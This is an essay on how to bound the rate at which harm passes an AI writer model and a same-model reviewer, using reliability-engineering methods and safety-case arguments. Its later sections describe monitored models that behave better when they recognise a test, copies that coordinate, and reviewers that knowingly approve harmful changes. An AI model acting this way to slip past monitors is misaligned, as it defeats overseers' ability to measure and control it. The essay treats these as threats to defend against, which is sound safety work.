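Comparing two monitors is enough to choose between them, but a safety case has to state how often harm will get through. Engineers can get this figure in four ways without assuming that the two components fail independently. They can treat the better component's failure rate as a ceiling on the pair's, assume that a fixed share of failures is common to both, test the pair as a single system, or argue that one component may be perfect.

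### The better component as a ceiling

If either component alone can prevent harm, the pair fails only when both fail, so it can't fail more often than the more reliable component. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives the example of two channels with probabilities of failure on demand of 0.001 and 0.0005, which fail together on at most 0.0005 of demands. This bound holds however closely the failures are related. The two rates alone don't give a tighter bound, because researchers have found no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation.

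For an AI writer and reviewer, the upper bound on the pair's failure rate is the rate at which the writer produces harmful changes, say 1 in 1,000. The reviewer's average miss rate can't lower this bound, because a reviewer that misses only 5% of planted errors might still miss every harmful change this writer produces.

The bound also assumes that the reviewer can only block changes. If it can also edit them, and its edits introduce harm on 1 in 5,000 demands, the bound rises from 10 to 12 in 10,000.

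### A fixed share of common failures

The β-factor method treats a share β of each channel's failures as common to both channels and the rest as independent. If each channel has a pfd of p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001, so both channels fail on about 1 in 10,000 demands. That is about a hundred times the rate if the channels failed independently, and about a tenth of the ceiling.

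The result is almost exactly proportional to β, so it is only as reliable as the evidence for β. Littlewood reported a range of 0.07 to 0.4 for hardware, but nobody has comparable service records for copies of a model. Chen, and separately Fortuna and Bertalanič, found error correlations on benchmarks that suggest higher values, but neither study measured how often a reviewer misses harm. A developer who measured this on this writer's harmful changes would have the conditional miss rate and would no longer need β.

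A correct estimate of β can also become wrong as the writer improves. Suppose the writer produces 1,000 harmful changes per million demands and the reviewer misses 100 of them. Further training then removes 80% of the harmful changes that the reviewer catches and none of those it misses. The writer now produces 280 harmful changes per million demands and the reviewer still misses 100, so β has risen from 0.1 to about 0.36. A safety case that used the old β would claim 28 missed changes per million demands instead of 100.

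### Testing the pair as one system

Testing the writer and reviewer together measures joint failures directly, so there is no need to estimate β. If the pair fails on a share p of demands, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this probability falls to 1% after about 4,600 tests. That many tests without a failure therefore give 99% confidence that the pfd is 0.001 or lower, and about 46,000 without a failure give the same confidence that it is 0.0001 or lower.

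*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that 95% confidence, in this classical sense, means the system had at most a 5% chance of passing every test if its true pfd was worse than the limit. It doesn't mean that the pfd has a 95% probability of being within the limit.

The Codex reviewer handles 4,600 changes in little more than an hour, but judging the outcomes takes far longer. If an expert needs half an hour to decide whether a change is harmful, 4,600 changes take 2,300 hours and 46,000 changes take 23,000 hours. Mistakes in judging also weaken the result. If the experts overlook half of the harmful changes that got through, 4,600 apparent passes support a pfd of only 0.002. If a copy of the reviewer judges the outcomes instead, it may overlook every harmful change that got through, and the test then supports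 no figure.

Bloomfield and Rushby also require testers to draw the demands at random from the mix that occurs in use, reproduce the real environment, and show that nothing builds up over time to make later demands different from earlier ones. A week of pull requests from one project would not meet these conditions, since many of them would involve the same code and the same misunderstanding.

One failed test roughly doubles the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, tabulate how many tests it takes to become 99% sure that the next 46 demands will all succeed, starting from the view that every probability of failure on demand between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It takes 4,602 tests if none fails, 9,229 if one does and 13,855 if two do. They cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright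 showing that, after developers fix a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix made no difference than to start counting again from zero. The same caution makes sense for a developer who retrains a model after a failed test.

Testers should also record what each component did, even when the pair succeeded. To illustrate why, Littlewood and colleagues suppose that an assessor already knows the separate pfds of their two channels and initially regards every joint pfd from 0 to 0.0005 as equally likely. The table gives the assessor's median estimate of the joint pfd after 10,000 tests.

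| Failures in 10,000 tests | Estimate from the pair's failures only | Estimate from each channel's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of A and 5 of B, none together | 0.00007 | 0.00005 |
| 10 of A and 5 of B, 5 together | 0.00038 | 0.00044 |
| None at all | 0.00007 | 0.00042 |

In the first row, fifteen separate failures with no overlap are good evidence that the channels tend to fail on different demands. In the second row, channel A failed all five times that B did, which looks worse than the number of joint failures alone.

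The last row is paradoxical because a test with no failures raises the estimate above the initial 0.00025. With the separate pfds fixed, failure-free demands can become more common only if the two channels' failures overlap more. Littlewood and colleagues attribute this defect to the assumption that the separate rates are known exactly. In practice, an assessor who expected about fifteen channel failures and saw none should suspect that the tests were easier than real use.

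### Adding what the assessor already believes

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, which describes the assessor's beliefs about the pfd before testing, and revises it as results come in. This gives a probability that the pfd is within the limit. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible range of values, and few assessors have evidence for so much detail.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports rather than a full prior distribution. For example, the assessor might state 90% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no worse than some engineering goal. The method then finds the prior that supports the claim least among all those consistent with that statement.

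Suppose the goal is a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and the claim is 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior places the assessor's 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000, the worst value that still meets the goal. It places the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Writing θ for the prior confidence, ε for the goal and b for the claimed limit, the confidence after n tests without a failure is at least

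θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

| Prior confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000 | Tests without a failure needed for 99% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2,700 |
| 50% | 5,100 |
| 10% | 7,500 |

Strong prior confidence that a system has no faults greatly reduces the testing it needs. For conventional software, that confidence comes from examining the design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if assessors are 95% confident that a system has no faults, and it has run for n hours without a failure, it will probably run for another 10n without one. Without that prior confidence, the chance of another n hours without a failure is only about 50%. They also describe "bootstrapping", in which a developer tests enough to justify the first year of use, and a year without failures then helps to justify the next.

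Neither method transfers easily to a language model, because developers cannot yet gain this kind of confidence by examining its design. A developer could base the prior on the model's test results, but the same tests could not then count as new evidence. Bootstrapping requires the future to resemble the past, which is hard to argue when a new model comes out every few months.

Salako and Muhammad stress that the least favourable prior depends on the claim, so a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. For their claim about the next 46 demands, the priors they tried required roughly ten times as many failure-free tests as the uniform prior. If the assessor's stated beliefs are too vague, one failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it.

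### When a model behaves differently in tests

All these calculations assume that the pair fails as often in tests as it does in use. A model that can recognise a test might fail less often in tests. Some made-up figures illustrate how this could affect an assessor who allows for three possibilities.

| Possibility | Before testing | After 4,600 passes | After 46,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, in tests and in use | 75% | 90% | 13% |
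| The pair fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, in tests and in use | 20% | 0.4% | Almost 0 |
| The pair passes every test but often lets harm through in use | 5% | 9.5% | 87% |

The first 4,600 passes are reassuring because they nearly rule out the second possibility. After 46,000 passes, the results look suspicious, because a pair that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands would have only a 1% chance of passing them all, while a pair that behaves well only in tests would be certain to pass.

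That reversal depends on the cautious assumption that even a sound pair fails on 1 in 10,000 demands. If a sound pair never failed, the probability of the third possibility would end at about 6%. But no number of passes can bring it below its starting value of 5%, because a pair of that kind always passes.

Salako and Zhao found a similar effect without any deception, in systems whose successes and failures may come in runs, which makes a long run of successes weaker evidence of reliability. If the assessor's prior confidence is too low, failure-free testing eventually reduces it, and in some cases a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none would. Isolated failures are probably reassuring because they suggest that the results do not come in long runs.

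A developer can reduce the problem by judging a random sample of real changes after they have gone through the normal process, because the model then has no test to recognise. This still won't reveal a disposition that depends on circumstances that haven't arisen yet.

### A component that may be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is legitimate. Their work began with the Sizewell B reactor. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

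A is the complex channel and B is the simple one. B is perfect if it will never fail, however many demands it meets. The derivation has three steps.

1. The pair cannot fail if A succeeds or if B is perfect. It can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. The pair's failure rate is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
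3. B is either perfect or not, whichever demand comes next. If the two probabilities are known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on the next demand, so

P(both fail) ≤ pfd of A × P(B is imperfect).

If A has a pfd of 0.001 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the pair fails on at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of demands. We can multiply these numbers because the chance that B is imperfect is the same for every demand, so it has no covariance with A's chance of failure. Simply multiplying two ordinary pfds would leave out the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula.

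But B has to be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable. The evidence would include a precise specification, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without a single failure, because one failure would show that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that such evidence could support a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

A large learned model cannot meet this condition. Nobody can precisely specify "harmful change" and prove that the model detects every instance, and reviewers of this kind are known to miss some. The probability of imperfection is therefore 1, so the bound is 0.001 × 1, the same as the ceiling that gives the reviewer no credit. An assured guard might meet the condition. If the writer tries to open a forbidden network connection on 1 in 1,000 tasks, and there is a 1% chance that the rule blocking such connections has any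 fault, the bound for that hazard is 1 in 100,000.

### Uncertainty about the two numbers

The third step of the derivation assumes both probabilities are known. In practice they are judgements, and the same evidence can change both. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor should also become less sure that B is perfect.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some shared mistake defeats both channels:

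P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pfd of A × P(B is imperfect).

They suggest 0.00001 for C, the limit that UK nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. This doubles the bound in the example to about 0.00002. If both channels' numbers improved to 1 in 10,000, the product would be only 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000.

An incident in 2005 shows what C has to cover. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The system had put the healthier of its two fuel computers in charge, but that computer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby explain that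 one mistaken idea of what counts as a healthy computer had disabled both the control and the warning. An AI developer would repeat the mistake by ignoring a reviewer's objection whenever the writer reported no problems.

A later result by Littlewood and Povyakalo holds however the assessor's beliefs about A and B are related, so it does not require a value for C. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that the probability of B being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000, can be at least 85% confident that the pair's pfd is below 1 in 100 million, because the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%.

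Testing can rarely establish perfection, because a program that almost never fails would pass the same tests. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore replace it with "quasi-perfection", a pfd too small to matter over the system's life. If ε is that small pfd, the bound becomes

ε × P(B is quasi-perfect) + pfd of A × P(B is not quasi-perfect).

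How small ε must be depends on how often the system is used. A reactor's protection system might meet 100 demands in 50 years, so a pfd of 1 in 10,000 gives it a 99% chance of never failing in that time. A guard that checked 100,000 code changes a day would need a pfd of about 1 in 3.7 billion to have the same chance of going one year without failing.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, points out that combining the perfection bound with test results can make the assessment far too optimistic. Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This assumption is pessimistic before testing, but if A fails in a test and B succeeds, it implies that B is certainly perfect. Popov also warns that a log of only the pair's failures can hide a failure of B that A covered, even though that failure should end the claim that B is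 perfect.

### Three wordings of the claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose stricter rules for the arguments in a safety case. Each step should be deductive, which means that the supporting claims, if true, guarantee the conclusion. Any condition needed to close a gap becomes a "side claim" with its own evidence. The evidence must also discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure of this is

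(P(evidence if the claim is true) − P(evidence if it is false)) / (the sum of the same two probabilities).

It is close to 1 for strong evidence and 0 for evidence that would be equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements such as "high" and "low" instead of exact figures.

Finally, the people making the case must search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The case is finished when no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. Smaller doubts can stay if someone has examined and accepted them.

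A safety case that relies on independence might read:

> The writer produces a harmful change on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and the reviewer misses at most 5% of harmful changes. The two run in separate sessions, so they fail independently, and a harmful change gets through on at most 1 in 20,000 demands.

The claim uses "so" to move from separate sessions to independent failures, but separate sessions do not guarantee independence. The sessions would be just as likely to be separate if the failures were dependent, so their separation has an evidential weight of 0. A good score on planted errors is also weak evidence. If a reviewer had a 90% chance of achieving it when failures were independent and an 85% chance when they were not, its weight would be about 0.03. The studies of separately written programs and of language models' shared errors are rebutting evidence. An assessor should reject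 this claim.

The second wording depends on a study of the pair in use. Suppose experts examine 300,000 changes from normal work and find that 300 were harmful and that the reviewer missed 45 of those. The upper 95% limits are about 1.1 in 1,000 for the writer's rate of harmful changes and 19% for the reviewer's miss rate.

> In this use, the current writer produces an accidental harmful change on at most 1.1 in 1,000 demands, and the current reviewer misses at most 19% of those changes. An accidental harmful change therefore gets past the reviewer on at most 2.1 in 10,000 demands, with 90% confidence. The claim does not cover deliberate harm, and it lapses when either model changes.

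Multiplying the two rates is logically valid because the second rate applies to the changes counted in the first. Each limit carries 5% doubt, and the total of 10% leaves 90% confidence in the result. The developer could also count the 45 misses directly, which gives a slightly lower limit of 1.9 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The developer needs the two-part calculation when the harmful changes come from a longer period, or a different sample, than the one used to measure the writer.

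The claim still depends on four side claims. The sample must represent current use, the experts must have recognised nearly all the harmful changes, the models and instructions must be the same as in the study, and the models must not have behaved differently because of the study. If the assessor has a 5% doubt about each, confidence in the claim could fall from 90% to as low as 70%. The second side claim deserves particular attention because if the experts overlooked another 30 harmful changes and the reviewer had passed them all, the observed rate at which harm gets through would rise from 1.5 to 2.5 in 10,000, above the claimed limit.

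Excluding deliberate harm keeps the claim accurate but doesn't remove the risk of such harm. A 1% chance of a disposition that lets harm through on 9% of demands adds 9 in 10,000 to the expected failure rate, more than four times the claimed limit. Another part of the safety case has to address that risk, for instance by relying on an assured guard.

A third developer might give the reviewer no credit:

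> Accidental harm gets through on at most 1.1 in 1,000 demands, because the writer produces it no more often than that. This figure does not depend on the reviewer, which is an additional precaution.

This claim is about five times weaker than the second and much easier to defend. It doesn't use the reviewer's miss rate, so no discovery about what the reviewer overlooks can undermine it. It does require evidence that the reviewer adds no harm of its own and that people have not relaxed other checks because the reviewer is there. It also depends on the writer's measured rate, which could be far too low if the writer has a hidden disposition.

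### Defeaters to record and answer

Five defeaters apply to almost any same-model arrangement.

| Defeater | What it undermines | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies learned from the same data | Any assumption that the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the writer's errors | A miss rate measured on the writer's own harmful changes |
| One update changes both copies | Every earlier measurement of the pair | New measurements before the updated pair goes into use |
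| The same model wrote the test cases | The miss rate, since the cases may omit errors that the model does not recognise | Cases from real incidents, expert readers or programs with known correct results |
| The harmful examples are unrepresentative | The miss rate, since it depends on the mix of errors | A comparison with the kinds of harm found in use, and new weights where they differ |
| The copies coordinate | Any measurement made when they had no reason to | No test on ordinary errors; the claim must exclude it and another safeguard must cover it |

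Shared training, which IEC 61508 would require a developer to analyse, rules out the first wording. The second can still hold, because a rate measured on the writer's own harmful changes already includes the effect of any blind spots the two copies share.

Developers can easily underestimate how much a model update weakens earlier evidence about the miss rate. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a test checker supported only by evidence that it worked well on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed slightly, that evidence doesn't apply to the parts that changed. With a language model, the developer usually cannot tell which parts of its behaviour an update has changed, so the old miss rate is of little use for the new pair until someone repeats at least part of the study.

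Model-written test cases can make a poor reviewer look excellent. A copy that misses 60% of the writer's harmful changes may miss only 3% of the writer's slips. A model that cannot identify its own misconceptions might write a test set containing only slips, and the copy's measured miss rate would be 3%.

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may stop looking for defeaters too early. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write a countercase, an argument that the claim is false. That team would need only one strong defeater. When the reviewer is the same model as the writer, the team could look for one kind of harmful change that the writer produces fairly often and the reviewer nearly always approves.

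### Operating data that should end the claim

A safety case should state in advance which results would cause the developer to withdraw it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold tied to a particular claim. Lagging indicators record harm that has already occurred, while leading indicators warn of trouble before anything serious happens. For a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians, a leading indicator is how often it comes within a metre of one.

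The most direct indicator for the second wording is a regular audit of randomly chosen changes, judged by people who do not see the reviewer's verdict. At the claimed limit of 2.1 in 10,000, an audit of 10,000 changes should find about two harmful ones that got through, and would find six or more only about 2% of the time. A developer could withdraw the claim if an audit found six or more, and investigate any misses if it found fewer. Two misses with the same cause deserve more concern than two unrelated ones, because they may point to a shared blind spot that the original sample tested too rarely.

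A single confirmed case of a reviewer recognising harm and knowingly approving it should end the claim, whatever the failure count, since every other copy has the same disposition. Proof that the models behaved differently in the study than they do in normal work should also end it. An update to either model, new instructions for the reviewer or a move to a very different kind of software should suspend the claim until the developer measures the pair again.

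Leading indicators can give earlier warning. The reviewer might start to flag fewer changes even though audits show the writer has not improved, or it might catch planted errors as well as ever while missing more real ones. To notice either, the developer has to record both the harmful changes the reviewer caught and those it missed.

While the second claim is suspended, the developer can fall back on the third wording if the evidence for the writer's own rate is still good. Updating the writer, or discovering that it behaves differently when tested, invalidates that evidence too, leaving only the claims for assured guards. Those claims have the strictest condition. If a guard that was supposed to be perfect lets through one action it should have stopped, Littlewood and Rushby would have the developer replace the whole guard, because repairing the fault would not restore the claim.
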